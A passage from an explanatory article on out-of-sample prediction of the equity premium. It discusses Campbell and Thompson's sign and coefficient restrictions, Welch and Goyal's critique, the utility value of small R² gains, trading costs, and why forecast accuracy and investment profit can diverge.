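| Smoothed ratio plus growth, less real interest rate | 0.27 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Most of the success comes from before 1980. Between 1980 and 2005, seven of the eleven fixed forecasts still beat the average in monthly data, but none scored above 0.16 per cent. In annual data only five beat it, and scores ranged from −7.98 per cent for the dividend-price ratio to 1.81 per cent. Campbell and Thompson attribute the ratio's poor score to companies returning more cash through share buybacks, which the ratio leaves out.

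Even so, fixing the coefficients prevented much larger losses. Without restrictions, the dividend-price ratio scored −16.19 per cent in annual data after 1980, and the smoothed earnings-price ratio scored −8.86 per cent, against 1.33 per cent with fixed coefficients.

### Why a false formula can forecast well

The steady-state formula is false if anyone takes it literally. It assumes that valuation ratios never change, and then uses their changes to forecast returns. It can still forecast better than a regression with the right form, because a forecast can miss the true expected premium in two ways:

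$$\text{expected squared miss} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far off the forecast would be on average if history could be run many times. Variance measures how much the forecast would differ from one run to the next because of chance in the data.

Suppose the true expected premium is 6 per cent. A regression with the right form forecasts 6 on average, but with little data its forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 points, so its expected squared error against the true premium is 16. A formula forecasts 4 on average, which is 2 points too low, but its standard deviation is only 1, so its expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. The noise in returns adds about 316 to both figures (the square of 17.79, the standard deviation of the annual premium), so the formula's mean squared error would be about 3 per cent lower than the regression's.

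Let $b$ be the true slope, $\hat b$ its estimate and $b_0$ a value chosen in advance, and measure the predictor $x$ from its mean. Ignoring the intercept, estimating the slope adds $\text{Var}(\hat b)\,\text{Var}(x)$ to the mean squared error, while fixing it at $b_0$ adds $(b - b_0)^2\,\text{Var}(x)$. The fixed slope therefore forecasts better whenever it lies within one standard error of the true slope. With 20 or 30 years of returns, that range is wide. The historical average is a regression with the slope fixed at zero, so it also avoids the error from estimating a slope. The valuation formula, which fixes the slope at one, beats the average if one is closer than zero to the true slope.

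As more data accumulate, the standard error shrinks and a false restriction becomes harder to justify. Campbell and Thompson accept this and suggest that the best future forecasts may rely more on data and less on theory than the best twentieth-century forecasts did.

The sign rules involve no such trade-off if the theory behind them is right. If the true expected premium is never negative, raising a forecast from −3 to 0 always brings it closer to that premium. The change can still increase the error in a particular month, because actual returns are often negative even when expected returns are not.

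### Welch and Goyal's reply

Welch and Goyal tested the two sign rules on 18 monthly predictors. They accepted that an investor could reasonably refuse to forecast a negative premium, and the rules improved many of the results. But the forecast rule often applied, setting the forecast to zero in 54.2 per cent of months for the dividend yield, 52.4 per cent for the smoothed earnings-price ratio and 32.3 per cent for the dividend-price ratio. From January 1992 the dividend-price regression forecast a negative premium, so an investor who followed the restricted version would have held bills for the rest of the 1990s boom.

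Eleven of the 18 predictors were significant in-sample, and seven of those eleven still had a negative out-of-sample R² with the rules in place. This count slightly overstates the failures, because two of the seven, the dividend yield and the consumption variables, had slightly smaller squared errors than the historical average, and their R² became negative only after the deduction for the number of coefficients. But the government publishes the consumption figures one or two months late, and the consumption variables' advantage disappeared when Welch and Goyal made the investor wait one month.

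Four predictors that were significant in-sample also beat the average out of sample: the equity share of new issues, the bill rate, the dividend-price ratio, and a measure of how highly investors value shares that move strongly with the market relative to shares that don't. The term spread beat the average too, and only just missed significance in-sample. All five did worse than the average over the last 30 years. The term spread's R² was 0.21 per cent over the full period and −0.81 per cent over those 30 years, and the equity share's was 0.30 per cent and −1.00 per cent. As in the annual tests, much of the success of the term spread and the bill rate came from the oil shock.

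Improvements produced by the rules can be fragile. The rules raised the relative-value measure's R² from −0.94 per cent to 0.15 per cent, but this depended on 66 months between 1957 and 1963 when the rules replaced negative forecasts with zero. Welch and Goyal wrote that they did not understand why those months mattered so much.

For some predictors, Welch and Goyal got quite different results from Campbell and Thompson using the same rules. The smoothed earnings-price ratio scored 0.43 per cent in Campbell and Thompson's test and −0.48 per cent in Welch and Goyal's, partly because Welch and Goyal used no data from before 1927. Their regressions therefore had less history, and they had no forecasts for the early 1930s, when the slope rule had helped most. The slope rule hardly mattered in their data. Leaving out doubtful early returns is defensible, but it removes the long record that Campbell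 and Thompson's valuation regressions relied on.

Welch and Goyal also did not test the strongest results, which came from forecasts with fixed coefficients. They were replying to a 2005 draft by Campbell and Thompson, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, whose abstract mentions only restrictions on signs.

### Hindsight

Campbell and Thompson took the "right" sign for the slope rule from the regression on the full sample, which includes data the investor would not yet have had, but this made little difference. The rule raised the monthly scores of the dividend and earnings ratios, for which value investors already expected a positive slope, and of ROE, which still predicted returns less well than the average. For the interest-rate variables, inflation, share issuance and consumption, where the right sign is less obvious, the rule changed each score by at most 0.01 of a point.

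There is more reason to worry about the forecast rule. The economic argument for it is old, but researchers proposed it after negative forecasts had failed badly in the 1990s. Campbell called his experience forecasting with regressions in those years "humbling". He concluded that he should estimate fewer coefficients and keep forecasts within a reasonable range, which is more or less what the restrictions do. By 2005 he and Thompson also had Welch and Goyal's 2004 draft, so they knew which regressions had failed. Their test therefore includes the years from which they learned what to restrict.

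The valuation formula depends even more on later knowledge. Gordon's version dates from 1962, 35 years after the scoring starts, and Campbell and Thompson seem to have added the fixed coefficients after the 2005 draft. They say they kept their methods simple so that nobody could accuse them of trying many and reporting the winners. At least nobody could have tuned the fixed coefficients, a zero intercept and a slope of one, to the data. All eleven fixed versions also beat the average over the full period, which supports their case to some extent. But every version divides by the market price, so the forecasts are closely related and shouldn't count as eleven separate successes.

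Pettenuzzo and colleagues later tested the forecast rule on 16 predictors, with forecasts from 1947 to 2010. The rule raised the monthly R² of 12 of them, but the average R² across all 16 rose only from −0.53 to −0.22 per cent, so the typical predictor still did worse than the historical average. They pointed out that the rule changes the forecast without correcting the regression, which will produce the same error the next time conditions are similar. Their own method re-estimates the coefficients so that the fitted premium is not negative at any past date, and it raised the average R² to 0.19 per cent.

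## Why can a tiny gain in accuracy be worth money?

Over their full sample, even the best of Campbell and Thompson's monthly forecasts had a mean squared error less than 1 per cent below the historical average's. A gain this small can still be worth money, because an investor can profit from market timing without explaining most of the variation in returns. Her gain depends on how much the forecast varies compared with the average premium, and Campbell and Thompson calculated how much it is worth.

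### Two investors

They split the excess return into three parts:

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average premium, $x_t$ is the part predictable at time $t$, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is noise. The predictable part has mean zero and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The R² is the predictable share of the total variance, $\sigma_x^2/(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$.

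A mean-variance investor with risk aversion $\gamma$ puts a share $w$ of her savings in stocks. If she expects a premium of $m$ with variance $v$, the stocks add $wm - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}w^2v$ to the value of her portfolio. This amount is highest when $w = m/(\gamma v)$.

1. The first investor can't see $x_t$. She expects $\mu$ every period and treats all the variation in returns as risk, so she always holds the same share, $\mu/[\gamma(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)]$. Her average excess return is that share times $\mu$, or $S^2/\gamma$, where $S$ is the Sharpe ratio of the stock market.
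2. The second investor sees $x_t$. She expects $\mu + x_t$, and only the noise is risky for her, so she holds $(\mu+x_t)/(\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$. Her average excess return is $(\mu^2+\sigma_x^2)/(\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$, which equals $\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2+R^2}{1-R^2}$.
3. Subtract the first average from the second, and divide by the first. The proportional gain is

$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}\cdot\frac{1+S^2}{S^2} \approx \frac{R^2}{S^2}$$

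The approximation is good when both R² and $S^2$ are small, as they are in monthly data.

Campbell and Thompson's example is the smoothed earnings-price ratio with both sign rules, which has a monthly R² of 0.43 per cent. The square of the market's monthly Sharpe ratio, 0.108, is about 1.2 per cent. Dividing 0.43 by 1.2 gives a gain of 36 per cent. In absolute terms, the gain is about 5.2 percentage points a year for an investor with a risk aversion of one, and 1.7 points for one with a risk aversion of three.

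In an invented example with the same Sharpe ratio, the premium averages 0.54 per cent a month and returns have a standard deviation of 5 per cent. With an R² of 0.43 per cent, the predictable part of returns has a standard deviation of 0.33 percentage points, which is tiny next to 5 but about 60 per cent of the average premium. So the expected premium might be 0.21 per cent in a poor month and 0.87 per cent in a good one. With a risk aversion of three, the first investor holds 72 per cent of her savings in stocks in both months and earns an average of 0.39 per cent over bills. The second holds 28 per cent in the poor month and, by borrowing, 116 per cent in the good one, and earns an average of 0.53 per cent over bills.

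In annual data, the same ratio has an R² of 7.9 per cent, and the squared Sharpe ratio is 11.8 per cent. Campbell and Thompson report a gain of 67 per cent, but the approximation is rougher here, and the exact expression gives about 81 per cent. Their absolute gain of 3.2 points a year, with a risk aversion of three, agrees with the exact expression.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Equity Risk Premium Prediction*, a late draft of their published article, Goyal and Welch (2006) accepted that small improvements in accuracy can produce much larger gains in this way, but mainly at short horizons. A monthly R² of 0.43 per cent reduces the root mean squared error by only about 0.01 of a percentage point, while the investor with a risk aversion of three earns about 0.14 of a point more each month, 14 times as much. By their figures, the multiple is only about four in annual data.

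### Paying for the extra return with risk

The second investor also takes more risk, since she sometimes holds far more in stocks than the first. For each investor, the penalty for variance at the best holding is exactly half the expected excess return. About half of the extra 1.7 points a year therefore compensates her for risk, and the certainty-equivalent gain is closer to 0.9 points.

The Sharpe ratio also separates the two. *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market* (2023) extends Campbell and Thompson's set-up to the Sharpe ratio of the timing strategy, whose square is $(S^2+R^2)/(1-R^2)$. With the smoothed earnings-price ratio, the yearly Sharpe ratio rises 17 per cent, from 0.374 to about 0.44. The portfolio's standard deviation also rises 17 per cent, and together these increases produce the 37 per cent rise in average return that the exact expression gives.

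### What the forecasts would have earned

Campbell and Thompson simulated an investor with a risk aversion of three who used the actual forecasts. Her stock holding had to stay between 0 and 150 per cent of her savings, so she couldn't bet against the market or borrow more than half of what she had. At each date she estimated the variance of returns from the previous five years of monthly data. The table shows her certainty-equivalent gain over using the historical average, in per cent a year, for monthly forecasts with and without fixed coefficients.

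| Forecast | 1927–56, unrestricted | 1927–56, fixed | 1956–80, unrestricted | 1956–80, fixed | 1980–2005, unrestricted | 1980–2005, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.03 | 0.11 | 1.93 | 1.46 | −3.69 | −1.32 |
| Earnings-price ratio | 0.86 | 1.80 | 0.28 | −0.51 | −0.80 | 0.74 |
| Smoothed earnings-price ratio | 0.53 | 1.89 | 0.75 | −0.04 | −2.73 | 0.46 |
| Smoothed ratio plus growth | −0.47 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
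| Smoothed ratio plus growth, less real interest rate | 0.36 | −0.20 | −0.38 | 1.07 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

After 1980, the investor using the unrestricted dividend-price regression would have paid 3.69 per cent of her savings a year to go back to the historical average. Fixing the coefficients reduced the loss to 1.32 per cent. Across all the valuation forecasts with fixed coefficients, 24 of the 31 monthly results and 30 of the 31 annual ones are positive. The one annual loss, of 0.95 per cent, is again for the dividend-price ratio after 1980.

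Campbell and Thompson used 50 basis points (half a percentage point) a year as their reference point. They wrote that their forecasts commonly achieved gains of this size, enough to cover substantial extra trading costs. Their claim is fair for the earlier periods, but after 1980 only one of the eleven fixed forecasts reached 50 basis points in monthly data, and three did in annual data.

These gains follow the formula only loosely. From 1927 to 1956 the fixed smoothed earnings-price ratio had a monthly R² of 1.33 per cent, which should be worth about 2.7 per cent a year after the penalty for risk. The investor got 1.89. In the next period the R² was 0.51 per cent, which should be worth about 1 per cent a year, and she lost 0.04. The cap on holdings is one reason. Stocks had such a high average premium that she would often have been at 150 per cent anyway, and a forecast that the premium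 will be even higher is no use to someone who can't buy more. (Some forecasts with a negative R² also produced gains, for reasons the next section takes up.)

Goyal and Welch ran a similar test with the sign rules and found gains of about 1.7 per cent a year for the term spread, 1.6 for the equity share of new issues and 1.1 for the bill rate. An investor who followed the dividend-price ratio would have lost about 1.2 per cent a year. About half of the term spread's gain came from holding more stocks while stocks did well.

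### Too good to believe

The same arithmetic is a reason to distrust very successful forecasts. Suppose someone reports a monthly R² of 5 per cent, which would be unremarkable in most sciences. Given the Sharpe ratio since 1871, the investor with a risk aversion of three would raise her average excess return from under 5 per cent a year to about 26 per cent, if she could borrow freely. Her yearly Sharpe ratio would rise from 0.374 to about 0.88. If a rule were that good, other investors would presumably have found it and traded on it until prices adjusted. Campbell and Thompson called such regressions "too profitable to believe" and thought investors should suspect they are spurious.

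A high R² is more suspicious at a short horizon than at a long one, because the squared Sharpe ratio grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. An R² of 5 per cent is more than four times the squared Sharpe ratio in monthly data but less than half of it in annual data. The high values that Fama and French found over several years are therefore easier to believe than the same values would be for one month.

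The published version of Lettau and Ludvigson's consumption-wealth variable used coefficients estimated from later data, and it would have done badly on this test. Its annual out-of-sample R² of 16.78 per cent would nearly triple an investor's average excess return if the squared Sharpe ratio were 11.8 per cent. A high R² is a good reason to check whether a forecast used later data, but it doesn't prove that it did, since investors can overlook a real pattern or be unable to trade on it.

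### What the formula leaves out

The formula ignores estimation error because it assumes the second investor knows exactly how $x_t$ is related to returns. It also assumes that the variance of the noise never changes. If a predictor forecasts high returns mainly when markets are turbulent, the investor may have no reason to buy more. For example, if the expected premium and the variance both double, her best holding stays the same. Campbell and Thompson's five-year variance estimate would adjust slowly to such a change, and they acknowledged that a predictor would be worth less to their investor if it also forecast variance. *On the Economic Significance of Stock Return Predictability* tests 26 predictors with volatility that varies over time, and concludes that volatility is critical to judging them because it affects both what investors learn about a predictor and how they act on its forecasts.

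The formula also leaves out trading costs, as do Campbell and Thompson's estimates of the gains. *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs* (2012) points out that most estimates of the value of predictability leave them out too, and that these costs could make the benefits of market timing minimal even if the predictability is statistically significant.

### After trading costs

An investor who uses the historical average also has to trade to bring her stock holding back to its target after prices move, so only the cost of the extra trading caused by a forecast should be subtracted from the forecast's gain. If trading costs 50 basis points of the amount traded, a gain of 50 basis points a year covers extra trades equal to the whole portfolio each year, or about 8 per cent of it each month. If trading costs 5 basis points, the same gain covers ten times as much extra trading.

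French (2008), quoted in *Regularizing stock return covariance matrices via multiple testing of correlations* (2024), estimated that the cost of trading American stocks fell from 146 basis points in 1980 to 11 in 2006. Goyal and Welch put the typical cost of buying and later selling large stocks at 38 basis points for institutions in the early 1990s, and higher for other investors and in earlier years. At 38 basis points, a strategy based on net share issuance would have cost slightly more than it earned, because it gained 1.5 basis points a month but required trading an extra 4.6 per cent of the portfolio. Valuation ratios produced their largest gains before 1980, when trading cost more.

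According to *The Devil in the Details* (Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues, 2025), an investor can now time the market with index funds or futures for less than 5 basis points a trade. Even this cost can be too high for a strategy that trades every day. The paper examines one that looks for "pockets of predictability", short periods in which forecasts have recently been working. Before trading costs, nearly all of its nine versions earned significantly more from 1990 to 2016 than their exposure to the market would explain. At 5 basis points a trade, none of these excess returns was statistically significant. At 10 they were close to zero, and at 20 they were all clearly negative.

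Monthly strategies trade less but can still lose most of their gains to trading costs. Aarab (2020), in *Switching between states and the COVID-19 turbulence*, combined 16 predictors in three ways and tested the forecasts from 1980 to 2020, with a risk aversion of three and the same limits on holdings as Campbell and Thompson. Before costs, ordinary regressions on the combined predictors gained between 0.54 and 1.17 per cent a year over the historical average. With costs of 50 basis points per transaction, the results ranged from −0.59 to 0.52 per cent, and none was significantly above zero. An investor who bought stocks at the start and held them did better than all three, with a gain of 1.51 per cent. Buying and holding was hard to beat in this period. In *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026), which charges its market timers 10 basis points per switch, a buy-and-hold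 investor turned one dollar into 104.63 dollars between May 1981 and December 2021.

Aarab got much better results by letting the coefficients depend on whether long-term interest rates were above or below short-term ones. After costs, these models gained between 3.58 and 5.54 per cent a year. The best of them, however, has a monthly out-of-sample R² of 4.12 per cent, about three and a half times Campbell and Thompson's squared Sharpe ratio. Stocks did better after 1980, so the squared Sharpe ratio for buying and holding in Aarab's own test is higher, at about 2.6 per cent, but the R² is still well above it. The gain was 18.66 per cent a year in recessions and only 0.89 per cent in expansions, so most of the evidence comes from six recessions. Short-term rates had usually risen above long-term ones shortly before recessions, and a researcher in 2020 knew this pattern far better than an investor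 in 1980 could have.

Dichtl, Drobetz and colleagues (2021) tested many strategies that earlier papers had reported as successful, allowing for trading costs and the number of strategies researchers had tried. Only a few still produced significant economic gains over the historical average. All of these used the "sum-of-the-parts" method, which forecasts the return by adding past earnings growth to the current dividend-price ratio. Like Campbell and Thompson's valuation formula, this method doesn't estimate a slope from past returns.

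## How can a forecast lose on accuracy and still earn money?

Some of the forecasts that would have made money for Campbell and Thompson's investor had larger squared errors than the historical average. To see why, it helps to start with an investor for whom this would be impossible.

### When accuracy and utility agree

Suppose the excess return has a constant variance $\sigma^2$, and a mean-variance investor knows what it is. If her forecast is $f$ and her risk aversion is $\gamma$, she holds the share $w = f/(\gamma\sigma^2)$ of her savings in stocks. When the excess return turns out to be $r$, the stocks add this much to the value of her portfolio, after the penalty for risk:

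$$wr - \frac{\gamma}{2}w^2\sigma^2 = \frac{2fr - f^2}{2\gamma\sigma^2}$$

The squared error is $(r-f)^2 = r^2 - 2fr + f^2$, so the numerator on the right equals $r^2 - (r-f)^2$. Averaging over all periods gives

$$\text{expected utility} = \frac{E[r^2] - \text{mean squared error}}{2\gamma\sigma^2}$$

Only the mean squared error depends on the forecast. The more accurate of two forecasts therefore always gives her the higher utility.

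In the three-year example from the opening section, the squared errors added up to 126 for the historical average and 69 for the regression, a difference of 57. With a risk aversion of 3 and a standard deviation of 18 per cent, $2\gamma\sigma^2$ is 1,944 in squared percentage points. Over the three years, using the regression instead of the historical average is worth 2.9 per cent of her savings to her (57/1,944).

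The historical average's mean squared error is close to the variance of returns, $\sigma^2$, so switching to a model gains roughly $R^2/(2\gamma)$ per period, where $\gamma$ is the investor's risk aversion. If $\gamma$ is 3, a monthly $R^2$ of 0.5 per cent adds about 1 per cent a year, and an $R^2$ of −0.5 per cent subtracts about the same amount.

This result assumes that the investor takes the forecast at face value and holds stocks in proportion to it, however extreme it gets. It also assumes that the variance is constant and known to her, and that whoever judges the forecast afterwards uses her utility as the measure of success. Whenever the more accurate forecast earns less money, at least one of these assumptions has failed.

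### The right signal at the wrong size

Many studies judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio. If an investor doubles every position, her mean excess return and its standard deviation both double, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same. But doubling a forecast can change its squared errors a great deal.

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, separate the two effects. They consider a strategy whose position $\pi$ in stocks equals the forecast, and write its mean squared error as

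$$\text{MSE} = E[r^2] - 2E[\pi r] + E[\pi^2]$$

The middle term is twice the strategy's expected return. The last term is its average squared position, which Kelly and his co-authors call leverage. Multiplying every forecast by $k$ multiplies the expected return by $k$ but the average squared position by $k^2$. Large enough forecasts therefore always lose on squared error, even if they are perfectly correlated with the true expected return. They use this to explain why many of their own machine-learning models had negative R² and high Sharpe ratios.

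Their formula assumes an asset with an average return of zero. For stocks, $r$ and $\pi$ can stand for deviations from the average premium. For simplicity, assume the forecaster knows that average. Suppose monthly returns have a variance of 100, in arbitrary units, and the predictable part $x$ has a variance of 0.5, so the true R² is 0.5 per cent. The table compares the correct forecast with one whose swings are three times as large as they should be and one that adds independent noise with twice the variance of $x$. The Sharpe ratios are annual and are for a strategy that bets only on the deviations.

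| Forecast | $E[\pi r]$ | $E[\pi^2]$ | MSE | R² (per cent) | Correlation with $x$ | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 |
| $3x$ | 1.5 | 4.5 | 101.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.24 |
| $x$ plus noise | 0.5 | 1.5 | 100.5 | −0.5 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

A regression with the right predictor could produce the forecast $3x$ if it estimated the slope at three times its true value. This forecast has an R² of −1.5 per cent, but it is high in exactly the months when the expected premium is high, so its timing strategy has the same Sharpe ratio as one based on the correct forecast. The noisy forecast has lost some of the signal, but its timing strategy still makes money on average.

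The noisy forecast also has smaller squared errors than $3x$, although its correlation with the signal is much lower. Pincheira and Hardy (2024) show in *The mean squared prediction error paradox* that reversals like this can occur when forecasts are inefficient, which roughly means that rescaling could improve them. They think such reversals may be fairly common in practice, since forecasts are often inefficient.

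Scaling down the predicted deviations would improve both of the bad forecasts in the table. The decomposition implies that a forecast beats the average only if $2E[\pi r]$ is greater than $E[\pi^2]$, which means that a regression of actual deviations on predicted ones must have a slope above one half. The slope is one third for both $3x$ and the noisy forecast, so both lose to the average. Cutting every predicted deviation to a third of its size would turn $3x$ into the correct forecast, with an R² of 0.5 per cent, and raise the noisy forecast's R² to about 0.17 per cent.

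An investor who uses the forecasts as they stand is much worse off than the Sharpe ratios suggest. With a risk aversion of 3, she would pay about 3 per cent of her savings a year to switch from $3x$ back to the historical average, because her positions swing far too much for the return they earn. She would pay about 1 per cent a year to stop using the noisy forecast.

Her Sharpe ratio also changes once she combines her bets with the average premium. If the market's yearly Sharpe ratio is 0.374, as in Campbell and Thompson's data, the correct forecast raises hers to 0.44. With the forecast $3x$ it is about 0.38, barely an improvement, and with the noisy forecast it falls to 0.35. Shrinking the noisy forecast to a third of its size would raise it to 0.40.

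So a negative R² doesn't show that a signal is worthless, but an investor has to know how much to shrink the forecast before she can profit from it. She could estimate the right amount by comparing past forecasts with past returns, but then she has another coefficient to estimate from noisy data.

### Limits on holdings

Most simulated investors can't fully act on extreme forecasts. An investor might have a risk aversion of 3, estimate that monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and be allowed to hold between 0 and 150 per cent of her savings in stocks. She reaches the upper limit when the forecast is 1.125 per cent a month. Forecasts of 1.2 and 3 per cent therefore lead to the same holding and earn her the same money, but if the return is 1 per cent, their squared errors are 0.04 and 4.

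In effect, the limits replace every forecast above 1.125 per cent with 1.125, and every negative forecast with zero. The link between accuracy and utility still holds if the researcher scores these trimmed forecasts. An R² based on the original forecasts counts errors that never cost the investor anything. Campbell and Thompson's rule against negative forecasts removes such errors when the forecast is below zero, but not when it is above 1.125 per cent.

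Limits on stock holdings can have a very large effect on performance. Han (2006), in *Return Predictability, Economic Profits, and Model Mis-Specification*, tested strategies that divide savings between the S&P 500 and one-month bills, with bill yields, yield spreads and the dividend yield as predictors. One model forecast returns from the three-month bill yield and allowed volatility to change. When the investor had to keep between 0 and 100 per cent of her savings in stocks, the model's Sharpe ratio was 0.56, compared with 0.43 for buying and holding. Without those limits, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.08 and its yearly risk-adjusted return fell from 2.59 per cent to −4.67 per cent.

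None of Han's models beat the benchmarks out of sample when holdings were free to vary. With the limits in place, the investor was entirely in stocks or entirely in bills about 70 per cent of the time. Han therefore tried a simpler strategy that ignored the size of the forecast and held only stocks when it was positive and only bills when it was negative. With the bill yield and the default spread as predictors, this raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.65 to 0.74. Han concluded that the predictors contained useful information about the sign of the expected premium but not its size.

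The results also fit a slightly different explanation. A negative forecast might correctly indicate that the premium is low, even if it is still positive. An investor who then moves into bills gives up a small expected return, but one who shorts stocks loses money on average. This would explain why the models still did badly under the Federal Reserve's margin rules, which made holdings much less variable but allowed some short selling.

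Limits on holdings can't make a predictor with no signal useful. Used alone, the dividend yield, the term spread and the default spread did not beat the benchmarks even with holdings kept between 0 and 100 per cent. The successful models' lead also shrank from 1979 to 2003, and they did poorly in the last ten years of that period.

### When risk changes

If the variance of returns changes from month to month and the investor knows its current value $v_t$, she holds $f_t/(\gamma v_t)$. Her expected utility is then

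$$E\left[\frac{r_t^2 - (r_t - f_t)^2}{2\gamma v_t}\right]$$

The investor also counts squared errors, but she divides each one by that month's variance. An error in a calm month hurts her more than an equal error in a turbulent month, because she holds more stocks when markets are calm. Mean squared error gives every month the same weight, so the large errors in turbulent months tend to dominate the result.

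For example, suppose half of all months are calm, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent, and half are turbulent, with a standard deviation of 9 per cent. Compared with the historical average, a model lowers the expected squared error by 0.1 in calm months and raises it by 0.2 in turbulent ones, so its R² is about −0.1 per cent. With a risk aversion of 3, an investor who uses the model gains 0.19 per cent of her savings in a calm month and loses 0.04 per cent in a turbulent one, so on average she gains even though the model is less accurate.

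In practice, an investor has to estimate the variance of returns, and a bad estimate can make a bad forecast useful. Suppose the expected premium is always 0.6 per cent a month and the standard deviation has just jumped from 5 to 10 per cent. An investor with a risk aversion of 3 should cut her stock holding from 80 to 20 per cent. But if she estimates variance from several years of past returns, her estimate will hardly have changed, and with an accurate forecast of 0.6 per cent she will keep about 80 per cent in stocks. A model that wrongly forecasts 0.15 per cent will lead her to hold about 20 per cent, as she should. She benefits because the model's forecast is low when risk is high.

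Timing based on risk can be profitable without a return forecast. In *Sequential Optimal Portfolio Performance*, Johannes, Polson and Stroud formed portfolios of the S&P 500 and bills step by step from 1980 to 2000, allowing for the investor's uncertainty about the models. A strategy that responded only to changes in volatility beat all their market-timing strategies. If a study pairs a new model with its own variance forecast but the historical average with a constant variance, profit attributed to the return forecast may therefore come from the variance forecast. Campbell and Thompson avoided this by using the same variance estimate for both.

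Better variance forecasts don't reliably produce better portfolios. When Han let volatility change in a model based on the bill yield, the model fitted the data far better, but its out-of-sample Sharpe ratio was no higher.

### Holding more stocks in a rising market

Welch and Goyal had a simpler explanation for some of the gains they found. A model can make money by keeping the investor heavily in stocks during a period when stocks do well, even if it can't predict which months will be good.

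With constant variance, this would not separate accuracy from utility. An investor who is too optimistic holds too many stocks, and the utility she loses from the extra risk matches her extra squared error. But limits on holdings cap that loss, so a very optimistic forecast can do no more harm than a moderately optimistic one.

Welch and Goyal's investor, like Campbell and Thompson's, had a risk aversion of 3 and could hold up to 150 per cent in stocks. Holding only bills was worth 40 basis points a month to her, holding only stocks was worth 79, and timing the market with the historical average was worth 82. An investor with a risk aversion of 7.48 would have been indifferent between holding only stocks and holding only bills. For a mean-variance investor, these numbers imply a premium of about 0.65 per cent a month and a standard deviation of about 4.2 per cent. The best constant holding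 of stocks would then have been about 125 per cent with a risk aversion of 3, and 50 per cent with a risk aversion of 7.48.

A forecaster who predicted an absurd premium of 5 per cent every month would have about twice the mean squared error of one who always predicted 0.42 per cent. With a risk aversion of 3, an investor who followed the first would always hold the maximum of 150 per cent in stocks, while one who followed the second would always hold 80 per cent. The first investor would do better by about 3.5 basis points a month, because she would be closer to the best holding of 125 per cent and the limit would stop her from going any further past it. With a risk aversion of 7.48, following the absurd forecast would make her worse off by more than 60 basis points a month.

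### Welch and Goyal's monthly results

Both kinds of disagreement appear among the 18 monthly predictors that Welch and Goyal tested with Campbell and Thompson's sign rules, eight of which are shown in the table. The R² again includes the deduction for the number of coefficients. The implied gains come from applying the constant-variance formula to an R² without that deduction, calculated from the errors using Welch and Goyal's own conversion. Gains are in basis points a month and assume a risk aversion of 3. The default return spread is the return on long-term corporate bonds minus the return on long-term government bonds.

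| Predictor | R² (per cent) | Share of months at the 150 per cent limit | Gain implied by accuracy | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term spread | 0.21 | 59.3 | 5 | 14.4 |
| Equity share of new issues | 0.30 | 55.8 | 7 | 13.7 |
| Net share issuance | −0.16 | 57.4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Default return spread | −0.29 | 44.9 | −2 | 1 |
| Bill rate | 0.25 | 16.4 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Relative-value measure | 0.15 | 13.5 | 5 | 6.1 |
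| Dividend-price ratio | 0.17 | 16.1 | 5 | −10 |
| Dividend yield | −0.04 | 16.4 | 2 | −14 |

Net share issuance and the default return spread have a negative R² but small positive gains. Net issuance is a weaker example than it looks, because most of its negative R² comes from the deduction and its squared errors were almost identical to the historical average's. Accuracy and gains disagree much more clearly for the dividend-price ratio. It was more accurate than the average, which should have been worth about 5 basis points a month, but an investor who followed it would have lost about 10.

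Welch and Goyal attributed the gains of models with larger errors to their tilt towards stocks. This explanation fits the top half of the table, where the investor was often at the limit and every predictor earned more than its accuracy implied. The dividend ratios seem to show the reverse effect, since they kept the investor in bills through most of the 1990s boom. Tilt can't explain everything, because the bill rate also earned more than its accuracy implied, though it did not often take the investor to the limit.

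As a check, Welch and Goyal repeated some of the calculations with a risk aversion of 7.48, at which holding only stocks was no better than holding only bills. The small gain from net issuance became a loss. The equity share's gain fell from 13.67 to 8.74 basis points a month, and the term spread's gain fell by about half. The investor using the dividend-price ratio might have broken even.

The change of sign for net issuance is good evidence of a tilt. In the constant-variance case, risk aversion changes the size of a gain but not its sign, so something other than accuracy must have produced the original profit. The smaller gains for the equity share and the term spread are harder to interpret. A more cautious investor makes smaller bets on any forecast, and without limits on holdings, raising risk aversion from 3 to 7.48 would reduce even a genuine timing gain by 60 per cent. The gains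 from these two predictors fell by less than that. The limits complicate the comparison because they also restrict the less cautious investor's gains, but a fall of one half doesn't show that half of the gain came from the tilt.

Another way to deal with the problem is to build a strategy with no tilt. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* judges predictors by portfolios designed to be neutral towards the market and to have a constant target volatility, so a predictor gets no credit for a general rise in stocks. Unlike R², this measure doesn't penalise a model when the market does better than the model predicted. If the forecast is 2 per cent and the return is 10, the squared error is 64, the same as if the return had been −6. But an investor who bought stocks because of the forecast would make money in the first case and lose it in the second.

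### How often do the two criteria disagree?

Of Welch and Goyal's 18 monthly predictors, 14 either beat the historical average on both squared error (before the deduction) and utility or lost to it on both. The exceptions are net issuance, the default return spread and the two dividend ratios. Accuracy was therefore a reasonable guide to whether a predictor would make money, but a poor guide to how much it would make.

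Economists had already noticed the problem in other markets. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-maximising firms pay for professional forecasts that are often hardly more accurate than a naive rule. They answered that the usual error measures might have little to do with a forecast's profits. For forecasts of Treasury-bill rates, they found only a very weak relationship between the size of the errors and the profits from trading on the forecasts, and often larger errors went with higher profits. Profits were much more closely related to how often a forecast got the direction of change right.

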